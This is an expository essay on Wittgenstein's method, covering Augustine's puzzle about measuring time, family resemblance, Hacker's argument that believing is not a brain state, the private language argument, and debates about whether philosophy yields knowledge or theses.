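Wittgenstein says that the solution is to compare what we mean by "measurement" in the two cases, but he leaves the comparison to the reader. It is easy to make. A teacher looks at the clock when an examination begins and again when it ends. Nobody tells her that she should have measured it while it was all there. Until it is over, she can say only how long it has lasted so far. If half of a rod has burned away, on the other hand, we can no longer lay a ruler along the whole of it. We can put these reminders side by side:

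| | Length of a rod | Duration of an examination |
|---|---|---|
| What we do | Lay a ruler along it | Read a clock at the beginning and at the end |
| What has to be there | Both ends at once | Only one end at a time |
| When we can give the result | While the whole rod is there | When the examination is over |

The table is a very small surveyable representation. It lets us see that "We cannot measure the past, because it has gone" follows only if "measure" has the sense it has for rods. Augustine needed the premise that we can measure a thing only if the whole of it is present. People who use clocks do not accept this premise, and Augustine himself accepted it only when he was doing philosophy.

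The dissolution works well here because it finds a definite gap in Augustine's reasoning, but it does not deal with every philosophical question about time. Some philosophers hold that only the present exists, so they have to explain what makes it true now that yesterday's examination lasted three hours. Describing how we use clocks does not show that they are confusing measuring time with measuring a rod. A Wittgensteinian would have to treat their question separately, probably by looking at how they use "exists".

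### Why the method does not look for definitions

People who are puzzled about time often ask for a definition. Wittgenstein thought this was usually a mistake, and compared their puzzlement to indigestion that feels like hunger but that eating does not cure. Someone proposes that time is the motion of the heavenly bodies. This is wrong, because we don't use the two expressions in the same way, and so it seems there must be another definition that is right. But most of us could not define "chair" either, and we are not puzzled about chairs.

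Philosophers have traditionally wanted definitions that state necessary and sufficient conditions, which are conditions that hold of everything the word applies to and of nothing else. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates asks for such a definition of knowledge and does not accept a list of examples. Since nobody in the dialogue can find a definition, it begins to look as if they do not know what "knowledge" means.

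Wittgenstein observed that games have no single feature in common. In section 66 of the *Investigations* he tells his reader to look for one instead of assuming that it must be there. Players at a chess tournament may not be amused, and someone playing patience has no opponent. Many ball games have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Tennis and chess need different sorts of skill, and ring-a-ring-a-roses needs hardly any. Each feature links some games and is missing from others. In the next section Wittgenstein calls these similarities "family resemblances", because members of a family may share a build, a walk, a temperament or an eye colour without all having any one feature in common. He also compares the concept to a thread, whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres and not from one fibre running its whole length.

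We explain what a game is by describing some games and adding that these "and similar things" are games (69). Learners use the word correctly after such examples, so the explanation leaves nothing out. Wittgenstein says that calling a word defective because it has no strict meaning would be like saying that the light of his reading lamp is no real light because it has no sharp boundary.

The philosopher Bernard Suits proposed a definition of "game" in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He said that to play a game is to attempt voluntarily to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts the rule that she must use a club. The definition works surprisingly well, but it is hard to find an obstacle in ring-a-ring-a-roses. Someone who replies that this is not really a game is recommending a tidier use of the word than the one we have. Even a perfect definition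 would not affect Wittgenstein's main point. People explained, understood and corrected the use of "game" for centuries without one, so they cannot have needed it to understand the word.

A more difficult objection is that everything resembles everything else in some respect. War has opponents, rules and winners, but we don't call it a game. Family resemblance therefore does not explain why we call some things games and not others. Wittgenstein could reply that it was not meant to. People keep the word's use stable by teaching it and correcting each other, and the similarities only show that they can do this without a feature common to all games.

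### Believing and states of the brain

When philosophers ask what believing is, they usually want to know what category it belongs to. Hume thought believing was a special feeling. Many philosophers now think it is a mental state, and Hacker, in *Of the Ontology of Belief*, quotes Williamson calling it "the paradigmatic mental state". Some, including Quine, have identified this state with a state of the brain.

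Hacker argues against the idea that a belief is a condition of something in the believer, and his argument has eight steps when we set it out in full. The idea is natural because a belief can begin on a particular day, last for years, and end when someone learns better, much as an illness can begin, last and end. If a woman has believed since she was at school that the First World War ended in 1918, it seems that something in her must have been in a certain condition all that time.

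1. A mental state is something that a person can be in, such as a state of anxiety, excitement or intense concentration.
2. Mental states lapse when the person falls asleep.
3. An interruption can break them off, and they can start again later. They also vary in intensity.
4. Believing has none of these features.
5. So believing is not a mental state.
6. Nor can anyone be "in a state of believing", so believing is not a state of any kind.
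7. Only a state can be identical with a state.
8. So believing cannot be identical with a state of the brain.

The reminders behind the fourth step are persuasive. The woman does not stop believing that the war ended in 1918 when she goes to sleep. A telephone call can interrupt her concentrating on a book about the war, but not her believing that it ended in 1918. She may be more anxious than her husband, and more convinced that the war ended in 1918, but she cannot believe it more than he does. Hacker adds other differences. Someone can be worn out by depression but not by a belief. If we ask the woman whether she is depressed and she is unsure, she thinks about how she has been feeling, but if she is unsure whether she believes that the war ended in 1918, she thinks about the war. If she does believe it, she is either right or wrong, but being cheerful does not make her either.

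These reminders show that believing is not like being anxious. The conclusion that it is "not a state of any kind" is much less secure. Hacker himself points out that people do not cease to be in good health, or poor, when they fall asleep. So the facts about sleep and interruption show only that believing is not a state of consciousness, and the brain has many conditions that last through the night. The sixth step therefore rests on the fact that we do not say "in a state of believing". Hacker argues that not every description of a thing gives a state that it is in. A lawn may be in a well-kept state, but it is not in a green state. He admits that he does not know why, but suggests that a thing can be in a state only if it could cease to be in it and remain the same thing. This does not rule belief out, because a person can give up a belief and remain the same person.

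Philosophers of mind have a more general reply. They use "state" in a technical sense, to mean any condition that has typical causes and effects. A belief that it will rain is the condition that dark clouds and weather forecasts tend to produce, and that leads someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. Computers have states in this sense, and keep many of them in sleep mode. The everyday use of "state of mind" therefore doesn't settle whether a belief is a state in the technical sense. Similarly, someone who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work in the physicist's sense, and it is no objection that he would call it hard work.

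Hacker allows technical senses as long as nobody draws conclusions that depend on the everyday one, and he would probably answer that philosophers of mind break this condition. Donald Davidson, for example, insisted that the mental states he was discussing were beliefs and desires as we ordinarily conceive of them. Wittgenstein imagines people deciding to say "unconscious toothache" when someone has a bad tooth that does not hurt. There is nothing wrong with this, and they can always translate the phrase back into ordinary language. But it can easily mislead people into thinking that scientists have discovered toothaches nobody feels. Similarly, we can define a "belief state" as a condition of the brain that helps to produce behaviour, but the definition does not show that what we ordinarily call beliefs are in the brain.

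This is a good answer to someone who relies on the definition alone, but philosophers of mind also have an argument. The woman took an umbrella and her neighbour did not, because she believed that it would rain. Some difference between them must explain this, and the theory is that the difference is her belief. Hacker replies that the belief explains her action in another way, by showing us what she thought counted in favour of taking an umbrella. He also doubts that we can count beliefs as we would have to count states. If someone believes that a book's cover is red, he believes that it is not green, not blue and not yellow, and it is unclear whether he is in one state or several. Hacker's opponents can say that one condition of the brain may give a person many beliefs, just as one map shows that a town is north of hundreds of others. We cannot settle this dispute by looking at the everyday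 use of "state". But the reminders do show that anyone who identifies beliefs with brain states needs an argument, which should explain how a condition of the brain could be something that a person has reasons for and is right or wrong to have.

Hacker thinks that believing is neither a mental state nor a disposition, and that there may be no general category it usefully falls under. So he describes the uses of "I believe" instead. In "The train leaves at six, I believe", the speaker is warning the listener that the time is not certain, which is different from describing how certain he feels. In "I believe you have a beautiful garden", the speaker indicates that he has heard about the garden from someone else. Someone who had seen it would say "I think your garden is beautiful". In "I believe that all men are equal", the speaker is taking a stand. Following Wittgenstein, Hacker compares these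 uses to an untidy scatter of points on a graph, and says that we would falsify the concept if we moved the points to draw a line through them.

### Pointing to a private sensation

We may also be tempted to think that each of us knows what "pain" means from his own case. On this view, I have a sensation, direct my attention to it, and decide to call it "pain". Nobody else can have or inspect my sensation, so nobody else can really know what I mean. *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument* (Law, 2025) notes that John Locke's theory of language seems to imply that all our words are private in this way, since Locke thought that they stand for ideas in the speaker's mind. Such a language would be more private than a secret code, which other people can work out. Samuel Pepys wrote parts of his diary so that others could not read them, but people eventually did.

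In section 258 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines someone who concentrates on a sensation, writes down "S", and plans to write "S" in a calendar whenever the sensation comes back. The idea behind this is that we give a word its meaning by pointing at a thing, and that we can point inwardly as well as outwardly. Hacker presents the opening of the argument against this idea as a series of reminders about what defining a word by pointing is.

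1. An ostensive definition explains a word by pointing to a sample. A decorator points to a square in a paint catalogue and says "That colour is peach-blossom pink".
2. A sample is something that we use to explain a word and as a standard for applying it. A ruler is a sample of lengths.
3. The decorator is not describing the square, because a description is no use to someone who does not yet know what the words in it mean. He is giving a rule, that we may call anything of this colour "peach-blossom pink".
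4. The sample therefore belongs to our means of description. It is like the measure and not like the thing we measure. A customer who has forgotten the name can point to the square and say "I want the walls to be this colour".
5. To define "S" by a private sensation, someone would need to use the sensation, or later a mental image of it, as a sample.
6. A mental image cannot be a sample.
7. So the person who concentrates and writes "S" has not defined anything.

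Hacker gives three reasons for the sixth step. First, nothing determines whether the image someone calls up today is the same as the one he called up yesterday. Second, he cannot hold the image up against a thing to compare them. Third, he cannot imagine something while he is perceiving it. The third reason is weak, because someone can look at his new wallpaper while picturing the old one, and comparing a thing with a remembered sample seems to require no more than that.

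The other two are stronger. Suppose a woman is buying thread to match a curtain at home. She may well choose the right colour from memory. But if she is in doubt, picturing the curtain again does not help, because any mistake in her memory may recur in the new picture. She has to go home and cut a piece off the hem. Wittgenstein says that someone who checks a memory against itself is like a man who buys several copies of the same morning newspaper to make sure that its news is true (265).

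Many critics have concluded that the argument depends on verificationism, the principle that a statement is meaningful only if there is some way to check it. Most philosophers have given up this principle. Judith Jarvis Thomson read the argument as verificationist, and Williamson has called this the simplest and clearest reconstruction. The critics add that memory can also be wrong about public things, so if the argument worked, it would rule out ordinary language too.

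Hacker thinks that Anthony Kenny refuted this reading in 1971. Kenny argued that the diarist first has to remember what "S" means, and that the question of whether he is right on each later day that he has the sensation arises only if "S" means something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* develops the point with two things the diarist could mean when he writes "S" for the second time. If he means "the sort of sensation I am having now", he cannot be wrong, but only because he has not said anything that could be true or false. If he means "the sensation that I called 'S' before", he is relying on an earlier definition, and whether there ever was one is what is in dispute.

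The encyclopedia also criticises Kenny for bringing back doubts about memory by worrying that the diarist might misremember his definition. On its reading, the trouble is that there may have been nothing for him to remember, not that his memory may be unreliable. This answers the charge of verificationism, at least in its usual form. It also explains why the argument does not threaten ordinary words, since the decorator's square exists whether or not anyone remembers it correctly.

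Law discusses three versions of the argument and rejects all of them. Against the claim that a rule must be one we can check, he describes a prisoner in solitary confinement who writes an exclamation mark in his diary on days when he sees a rat. One day he wonders whether the mark stands for days with a rat or days without one. He has no way to check, but surely he has been following a rule. The example shows that people can follow rules they cannot check at the time. It is less effective against Law's target, Hans-Johann Glock, who says only that a check must be possible in principle. A guard who looked in every day could work out what the mark meant, but nobody could do this for "S" if "S" is private in the required sense.

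Law has a more serious objection to the version that relies on background. Wittgenstein says that naming a sensation presupposes a great deal of "stage-setting" in the language (257). If someone points to a pencil and says "tove", a listener can't tell whether the word means the pencil, its colour, or the wood without already knowing what sort of word it is. Law accepts this, but infers that public language cannot have started with ostensive definitions either. He asks why a private language could not start in whatever other way public language must have started.

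A Wittgensteinian would say that the other way was a shared practice in which people reacted to things and to each other, and corrected each other. The diarist has nothing of this kind. Wittgenstein considers a case in which he does (270). If the diarist finds that his blood pressure rises whenever he writes "S", the sign becomes useful, because he can tell without an instrument that his blood pressure is going up. But then other people can understand the sign too. This is a good reply, though it goes beyond the steps Hacker lists. Those steps show that inward pointing does not explain how a word gets its meaning. To show that there could be no private language of any sort, Wittgenstein also needs his account of following a rule.

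### Dissolving a problem and changing the subject

Critics often feel that a Wittgensteinian has changed the subject instead of solving their problem, and sometimes they are right. One sign is that the same treatment would dissolve claims that are not confused. Hacker once asked a string of odd questions, such as whether a brain can be narrow-minded or speak English, to try to show that it makes no sense to say that the brain thinks. A commenter on Leiter Reports replied with equally odd questions about "Sound is vibration in the air", such as whether a vibration can be high-pitched and whether sound, if it is motion, is going anywhere. Sound is still vibration, despite these questions. Odd questions can make us suspect that someone has run two uses of a word together, but the philosopher still has to say which uses they are and where the person's reasoning depends on confusing them. Wittgenstein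 does this for Augustine when he identifies the two uses of "measure".

A dissolution must also address the words in the sense the puzzled person gave them. Hacker says that if a problem comes from unclarity about an expression, replacing the expression only hides the problem. A scientist who defines a "belief state" and finds it in the brain has not yet told the woman with the umbrella anything about her belief. By the same standard, a philosopher who reminds the scientist that people do not say "in a state of believing" has not yet addressed belief states as the scientist defined them.

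Wittgenstein gives a test for whether the diagnosis is right. We call someone misled by a form of expression when we would say that he would talk differently if he were aware of a certain difference in how his words are used. Augustine could compare rods with examinations and agree that he had been treating an hour as a length. If he said instead that he knew all about clocks and had never thought of time as a length, Wittgenstein would have to look for another picture or admit that the question was not a confusion.

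A question is not dissolved just because someone stops worrying about it, since he may only be tired of it. Wittgenstein wrote that the real discovery is the one that enables him to break off philosophising when he wants to (133). According to his friend Rush Rhees, he later said of this remark, "But that's a lie; I can't". A question may well come back after someone has dissolved it, because the words that suggested the picture are still in use. But when Augustine's question comes back to someone who has understood the answer, he can say which step in the question he no longer accepts.

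## Does philosophy then yield any knowledge, and is the ban on theses itself a thesis?

Someone who understands why Augustine's puzzle about measuring time is a confusion has not found out anything about time, which raises the question of whether he has found out anything at all. Hacker gave his best-known answer in the title of a 2009 essay, *Philosophy: A Contribution, not to Human Knowledge, but to Human Understanding*. The essay rejects the old assumption that philosophy is a "cognitive discipline", a subject whose purpose is to add to what people know.

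### Two thousand years without agreement

Hacker's argument that philosophy is not suited to extending knowledge begins with the history of the subject. As Olsen (2014) summarises it in *Philosophical Theory-Construction and the Self-Image of Philosophy*, philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years and have often tried to give their subject its own method and subject matter, but they still have no body of agreed truths. Hacker made the same point in an interview, *Peter Hacker tells James Garvey that neuroscientists are talking nonsense*. He said that scientists can point to libraries full of facts and well-confirmed theories, but a philosopher asked for a handbook of established philosophical truths has "nothing to show".

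Philosophers have not even agreed about what they are studying. Hacker reviews some of the proposals in his London lecture and his 2015 paper. Plato thought philosophers investigate eternal truths about the essences of things. Descartes was looking for certainties on which all other knowledge could rest, and Hume for a science of the mind. Bertrand Russell thought philosophy was about the most general facts in the universe. Hacker thinks metaphysicians who study possible worlds are only the latest in this series.

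He is also sceptical of philosophers who announce that progress is about to begin. In the 1970s the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett thought that philosophy had found its proper starting point in the work of Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, but that people took half a century after Frege's death to realise this. Hacker points out in a footnote that this dates the realisation to 1975, two years after Dummett published his own book on Frege. When Williamson wrote in 2007 that philosophy had perhaps reached the end of its beginning, Hacker called this wishful thinking.

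The history does not prove Hacker's conclusion, because the lack of agreement could have other causes. Russell suggested that people stop calling a subject philosophy once definite knowledge about it becomes possible. Physics and psychology both used to be parts of philosophy, so philosophers may have contributed a great deal of knowledge that is now credited to other subjects. Hacker replies that psychologists took over Hume's science of the mind "without any slimming down of philosophy". He is right that the philosophical questions about the mind remain, but they may have answers that nobody has found yet.

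Olsen has a different explanation. Scientists test theories by observation, and to do this systematically many of them have to work on the same research programme. Philosophers test theories by constructing rivals and attacking assumptions that others take for granted, so they will go on disagreeing however much they learn. For example, many linguists have had a lot of success explaining the meaning of a sentence by the conditions under which it would be true. The philosopher Robert Brandom nevertheless wrote a 700-page book that explains meaning by the inferences people may draw. Olsen thinks this was worth doing even if Brandom is wrong, because the established theory still has trouble explaining what a speaker's ability to use a language consists in.

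Olsen also thinks philosophers have learned that many theories fail, such as the theory that the meaning of a word is an image in the speaker's mind. He thinks they have made some discoveries too, for example that knowledge is not just justified true belief. Suppose a man looks at a clock that shows three o'clock, and it is three o'clock, but the clock stopped twelve hours ago. The man has a true belief and a good reason for it, but he does not know what time it is. Most philosophers accept cases of this kind as counterexamples.

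Hacker could accept much of Olsen's list. The stopped-clock example shows how we use the word "know", and the list even includes Wittgenstein's conclusion that there can be no private language. Olsen himself doubts that facts in the world make philosophical claims true. So they disagree less about the results than about whether building theories is a sensible way to get them. Olsen objects that Hacker would have most philosophers give up what they do, and he thinks this is too much to ask. But that is not evidence that Hacker is wrong, since astrologers could have objected to their critics in the same way.

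Olsen's explanation still weakens the argument from history, since we would expect the same disagreement whether or not philosophers were adding to knowledge. The argument also counts against Hacker's own view. More than sixty years after Wittgenstein's death, philosophers still disagree about private language. If disagreement shows that philosophers do not produce knowledge, it seems to show equally that they do not produce understanding. Hacker therefore has to rely mainly on Wittgenstein's argument that there are no necessary facts about the world for philosophers to know.

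### Knowledge and understanding

Hacker explains the difference between knowledge and understanding by comparing language to a fishing net. We all know how to use the net to catch "empirical fish", but it is very hard to describe and easily gets tangled. The philosopher untangles it and shows the confused fishermen that a tangle is not a new kind of fish. He needs no new information to do this, but he and the fishermen come to understand better how the parts of the net fit together.

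Knowledge differs from understanding in that we can get it by being told things. A chess player can learn from a book that a king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a king on its own, but to understand why, she has to work through the positions herself. Hacker told Garvey that understanding, unlike knowledge, cannot pass from one generation to the next, and that each generation has to work for it. When he was young, people thought they had got rid of "sense data", the private objects that earlier philosophers believed we perceive directly instead of tables and chairs. He now finds the same confusion in talk about "internal representations". A handbook would not have prevented this, because a student could learn by heart that believing is not a mental state and still be as confused as before.

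Understanding physics takes work too, and nobody can understand relativity for a student. But an engineer can use a physicist's formula without understanding where it comes from, whereas it is hard to think of a use for a philosopher's conclusion that one does not understand. This supports Hacker's view that understanding is what matters in philosophy, but philosophers who achieve it may still learn something new.

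### What do we learn when we realise something?

By 2015 Hacker had come to think that his slogan needed qualifying. People who study Wittgenstein, he says, come to know things that nobody knew before him, for instance that mathematics is a motley of norms of representation, or that we do not learn the names of sensations by looking inward. They learn these things by "realisation" and not by discovery, which means that they put together things they already knew and grasp consequences they had not noticed. Hacker insists that what they learn is about our concepts and not about the things we use those concepts to describe.

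It is doubtful that this is a third thing besides knowledge and ignorance. Suppose a player who knows only the rules of chess works out that two knights cannot force checkmate. She has only drawn a conclusion from what she already knew, yet she now knows something she did not know before. If she was the first to see it, we would say she had discovered it. And no one can realise something that is not so. If Hacker has realised that believing is not a state, then it is not one. Realising is therefore, like noticing, a way of coming to know something. Hacker said nearly as much to Garvey: "Realization is indeed a dawning of knowledge."

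Hacker's considered view is that philosophy does yield knowledge, but only of our own concepts. This is more plausible than the view in the title of the 2009 essay, but it makes the argument from history harder to use. If there are truths about our concepts, there could be a handbook of them, and Hacker's own large volumes on human nature come close to being one. He then has to explain why other philosophers do not accept these truths. He says that prejudices get in the way and that some uses of words are very hard to survey. But a metaphysician could explain disagreement about necessary truths in the same way.

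Hacker's dispute with Marconi about "understand" shows how hard it can be to agree even about a familiar word. Wittgenstein said that understanding is akin to an ability. Dummett objected that this fits "She understands English" but not "She understood what he said", which reports something that happened on one occasion. Marconi raised a similar objection in his 2014 review of Hacker's essays. He says that someone who asks "Did you understand what I said?" is asking whether you exercised an ability, not whether you have it. Similarly, someone who asks whether you saw the house on the hill is not asking whether you are blind.

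Hacker replies that understanding a remark, unlike repeating it or acting on it, is not something we do. If someone says "Pass the butter, please", the listener shows that he has understood by passing the butter or by explaining what the speaker wanted. Hacker thinks "understand" has the same sense whether we understand a language or a remark, just as "know" has the same sense in "He knows English history" and "He knows that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066". This is a good answer to Dummett's claim that "understand" has two senses, but Marconi can still say that understanding a remark happens at a particular time and having an ability does not. All three knew how to use the word, but being reminded of its use did not bring them to agree.

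### Is "there are no theses in philosophy" a thesis?

In section 128 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that nobody could ever debate a philosophical thesis, because everyone would agree with it. But most philosophers do not agree that philosophy has no theses. If that claim is itself a philosophical thesis, it is false.

Williamson makes a similar complaint about vagueness, the lack of sharp boundaries in words like "heap". Some followers of Wittgenstein hold that nobody can give a systematic theory of vagueness. Williamson responds, as quoted in Hutto's *Philosophical Clarification, Its Possibility and Point* (2009), that this view "is just one more theory of vagueness".

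Hacker replies that we have to know what Wittgenstein meant by a thesis. Friedrich Waismann belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who admired the *Tractatus*. Around 1930 he tried to set out the book's ideas more accessibly in a document called *Thesen* ("Theses"), which consisted of pronouncements about the essence of the world, language and logic. Hacker thinks Wittgenstein had this document in mind. One of its theses is that reality consists of facts and not of things. A similar but harmless remark is that a description of reality is a statement of facts. This only tells us that we can replace one phrase with the other, and nobody who understands both would object.

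"There are no theses in philosophy" is not about the essence of the world, so it is not a thesis in this sense and does not refute itself. Hacker similarly says that Wittgenstein's denial that there are theories in philosophy is not a theory but a "grammatical elucidation of what philosophy now is".

This is difficult to accept as a description of how we use the word "philosophy", because we also apply it to the work of people who put forward theories of perception, freedom or knowledge. Hacker thinks such theories cannot succeed, mainly because of Wittgenstein's account of necessity. He is entitled to that conclusion, but it is open to debate.

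Marconi has doubts about the other conclusions too. Anyone who knows the words can see that red things are coloured and that bachelors are unmarried. But even the most competent speakers may never have thought about whether arithmetical propositions are norms of representation, or whether there could be a private language. Hacker conceded, in a paper that Marconi discusses, that "not all grammatical propositions are immediately obvious". Marconi asks what the point is of insisting that nothing is hidden if it takes a long and painstaking analysis to see these things, and many people are still not satisfied.

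He adds that philosophers choose which uses of words to look at. Hacker once objected to Frege that concepts, as we use the term, are ways of using words. Marconi thinks this would surprise ordinary speakers.

Hacker answers that a conclusion can be surprising even if every step towards it is familiar, and he gives the argument against private definition as an example. He says that nobody can sensibly disagree with the steps, and that if someone does, he has not understood and the philosopher must explain more clearly. This is reasonable for the step that a definition by pointing is not a description, but less so for the step that a mental image cannot be a sample. A critic who denies the second may understand the words and have a counterexample. If we treated every disagreement as a failure to understand, nobody could show that Hacker had described a rule wrongly.

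Hacker does not need to go this far. Chess players can check each step of the argument about the two knights, and any mistake they find is about what the rules allow. Hacker could say the same about the steps in a philosophical argument. He would then have to accept that people can debate what philosophers say, but he could still deny that philosophers put forward theses about the essence of things.

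### Horwich on "T-philosophy"

Paul Horwich defends a version of the view that deals with the objection more simply. In *Wittgenstein's Metaphilosophy* (2012) he criticises what he calls "T-philosophy", which is both traditional and theoretical. T-philosophers want a general account of something that is everywhere yet puzzling, such as time or truth. They reason without experiments, trying to organise and explain our common-sense beliefs and sometimes correcting them.

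Horwich describes eight stages that philosophers go through in acquiring a problem and getting rid of it. His longest example is consciousness, and we can follow the stages in the case of pain:

1. A philosopher expects, as a scientist would, to find a simple principle that explains what pain is.
2. He notices that "I feel a pain" resembles "I see a red patch".
3. He stretches the resemblance and concludes that both sentences report something the speaker has observed. The pain must then be in a private place that only she can see into.
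4. He also notices differences. She might be wrong about the colour of the patch, but we have no use for "I thought I was in terrible pain, but I was mistaken".
5. The resemblance and the differences seem to conflict, because pain is supposed to be an object that someone observes and yet cannot be wrong about.
6. He finds pain deeply mysterious.
7. He and his colleagues propose theories to remove the mystery.
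8. Someone points out that the two sentences were never as similar as he thought, and that without the third stage there was no mystery.

Horwich says that by "theory" Wittgenstein meant a hypothesis about a hidden reality that we can know about only by conjecture. The eight stages describe how people become confused, and Horwich does not count a description like this as a theory. So Wittgenstein would contradict himself only if he used a theory of the forbidden kind to forbid theories.

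Horwich gives up T-philosophy because he thinks it rests on a bad analogy with science. In *Wittgenstein's Traction*, an interview in Berfrois, he gives the example of truth. Properties such as being magnetic tend to have an underlying nature that scientists can find, and philosophers assume without good reason that truth must have one too. On Horwich's view, to say it is true that snow is white is to say little more than that snow is white, so truth has no underlying nature to find.

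Horwich can call T-philosophy hopeless without doing T-philosophy, just as people can call astrology hopeless without doing astrology. He doesn't have to pretend that everyone agrees with him. But he needs evidence that his diagnosis fits most philosophical problems, and he works through only a few of them in detail. His reviewer Jan Arreman suggests that Horwich overgeneralises, as he accuses T-philosophers of doing, and that a paradox may be a reason to revise our principles. When Russell found a contradiction in the accepted assumptions about sets, for example, mathematicians changed the assumptions.

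A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that Wittgenstein had no such formula. He kept returning to the same problems with new comparisons, and did not expect philosophy to come to an end. Horwich later allowed, in a reply to Williamson, that some philosophy outside T-philosophy could be worthwhile, including Quine's kind, which relies on evidence as the sciences do. This concession makes his view easier to defend, but it also lets philosophers escape his criticism if they can show that evidence bears on what they say.

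### Maps and therapy

Wittgenstein's followers disagree about whether he asserts anything general. Hutchinson (2007), in *What's the Point of Elucidation?*, sorts readers of the *Investigations* into three groups. Doctrinal readers, among whom he counts Kripke and Strawson, think Wittgenstein had theories, such as that the meaning of a word is its use. Hutchinson objects that Wittgenstein says this only of "a large class of cases" (43), whereas a theory of meaning would have to cover all cases. Hacker also rejects the doctrinal reading. He takes the remark to mean only that we can usually replace "the meaning of a word" with "the use of a word".

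Hacker, Glock and Kenny hold the elucidatory reading, on which Wittgenstein describes the rules of our language to give us an overview of it. The overview removes confusions, but it is also worth having afterwards, like a map. Gordon Baker held this view while he was writing the commentary with Hacker. From about 1990 he defended the therapeutic reading, on which Wittgenstein only frees particular people from particular confusions. Baker saw himself as an ally of the American philosophers Stanley Cavell, Cora Diamond and James Conant. Hutchinson also defends the therapeutic reading.

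Hutchinson's example is a philosopher who assumes that any explanation of the mind must be about physical causes. An elucidatory reader would tell him that he has misused a word. A therapeutic reader would show him other kinds of explanation and try to get him to see them as possible. If he freely accepts them, he is no longer bound by his old assumption. For Hutchinson, an overview is clear only if it has this effect on the person it is meant for, and it may do so only once.

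This escapes the self-refutation objection more completely, since someone who asserts nothing general has not asserted that there are no theses. Hutchinson thinks that elucidatory readers, by contrast, commit Wittgenstein to a picture of language as fixed and open to survey from outside. A philosopher who surveyed it that way would be a kind of policeman, and would have trouble making sense of poets and new concepts. Hutchinson also asks what the map is for, if not for helping someone who is lost.

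Hacker can answer the first two charges. People write grammars of English in English, so they can describe a language without standing outside it. A map of a city is useful even though the streets change, if somebody keeps it up to date. He also lets people use words in new ways if they explain what they mean. The question about the purpose of the map is harder for him as an interpreter, because Wittgenstein wanted only an order "with a particular end in view" (132). But a general map may be worth making even if Wittgenstein did not want one.

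The therapeutic reading has its own problems. A neuroscientist who says that the brain makes decisions may be content, in which case a therapist has nothing to offer him, whereas Hacker can tell him that he is wrong. Hutchinson suggests that a philosophical problem is itself a mental disturbance, rather than the cause of one, and that it often comes from an unacknowledged picture of how things must be. These are general, disputable claims about philosophical problems. He could treat them as rules of thumb for the therapist, but then he would need to show that they usually work.

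He also suggests that Wittgenstein seldom mentions therapy because a therapist has to be somewhat covert about what she is doing. This is a strange recommendation for philosophers, since stating their reasons openly lets other people find their mistakes. Someone might also accept a bad comparison as readily as a good one, and a therapeutic reader of Wittgenstein would find it hard to explain what is wrong with that.

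Hutto looks for a middle way. He argues that philosophical clarification can give us insights that are not theories but are worth more than relief from a worry. He connects this idea with Wittgenstein's remarks on the anthropologist James Frazer. Frazer thought that people who perform magical rites have false beliefs about what the rites will do. Wittgenstein thought we understand such rites better by connecting them with things we do ourselves, such as kissing a picture of someone we love, which we do without believing that it will affect the person. The comparison involves no hypothesis about how any rite began, but it can help readers understand magic even if they were never troubled by it.

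The comparison could still be wrong. If people who burn an effigy of an enemy told us that it would kill him, and were surprised when it did not, Frazer would have been right about them. Hutto's insights are therefore open to correction, which makes them more like ordinary knowledge than he may want. He also notes that some philosophers, including Brandom, use "theory" for accounts that only describe how we talk. If those are theories, so is Hacker's overview, and the ban on theories is little more than a choice of words. The ban has content only if a theory must make hypotheses about something hidden. A philosopher who accepts it can still say general things about our concepts, as long as he admits that he may have described them wrongly.

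### How we should live

Hacker makes an exception for ethics, politics and law, where he thinks philosophers may debate how we should live as well as clarify concepts. He says these questions have been part of philosophy since Socrates, and that giving them up would be a disaster. As far as Hacker can judge, Wittgenstein's views on morality had an "extreme personal and existential character". Hacker would have expected him to think about ethics more as Aristotle and Hume did, by starting from what human beings are like.

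Clarification can help with such questions but cannot settle them. In a debate about assisted dying, philosophers can explain how killing differs from letting someone die, and what counts as consent. But two people who agree about all of this and about the medical facts, and who use the words correctly, may still disagree about whether a doctor should be allowed to give a dying patient a lethal drug. One may care most about the patient's right to choose, and the other about the pressure such a law would put on people who are old and ill.

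Hacker has said little about what philosophers achieve in these debates. In a footnote to his 2009 essay he wrote that he would like to recognise a further form of progress in moral, political and legal philosophy, but that the question needed separate treatment. He does say that the debate is rational, so presumably some positions are better supported than others. Participants make claims that others reject, and these are theses in the everyday sense, even if they are not claims about the essence of the world.

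The exception also makes it harder to rely on the argument from history. Philosophers have disagreed about how to live for as long as they have disagreed about what there is, and they have no handbook of moral truths. Yet Hacker does not conclude that they should stop arguing about how to live. He can reply that moral philosophers help us decide what to do, whereas metaphysicians claim to describe the world. But then his objection to metaphysics is that there is nothing of the right kind for it to describe, and two thousand years of disagreement add little to that objection.

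## How can a philosopher know what makes sense, and why not change the words?

A philosopher who describes the rules for using words is describing how millions of people talk, and he has never met most of them. It seems he should have to find out how they talk. At a philosophy conference at Stanford in December 1957, two colleagues from Berkeley, the logician Benson Mates and the young Stanley Cavell, debated whether he must.

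### Mates and Cavell

Mates took his main example from Ryle's *The Concept of Mind*. Ryle wanted to get rid of the theory that every voluntary action begins with an inner act of will. He said that we ordinarily ask whether an action was voluntary only when it seems to have been someone's fault. For example, a pupil who makes a noise in class is guilty if he laughed but has an excuse if he sneezed. Ryle thought that philosophers had stretched the word by asking of every action whether it was voluntary, and that this had produced a largely spurious problem about free will. But J. L. Austin, another Oxford professor, wrote that we may "join the army or make a gift voluntarily", and neither is usually a fault. Hansen reports in *Must We Measure What We Mean?* that Mates asked what hope there was of agreement among speakers in general if two Oxford professors could not agree. Mates thought claims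 about ordinary use needed proper evidence. An investigator could collect many uses of a word and look for what they have in common, or ask speakers what they mean and confront them with counterexamples.

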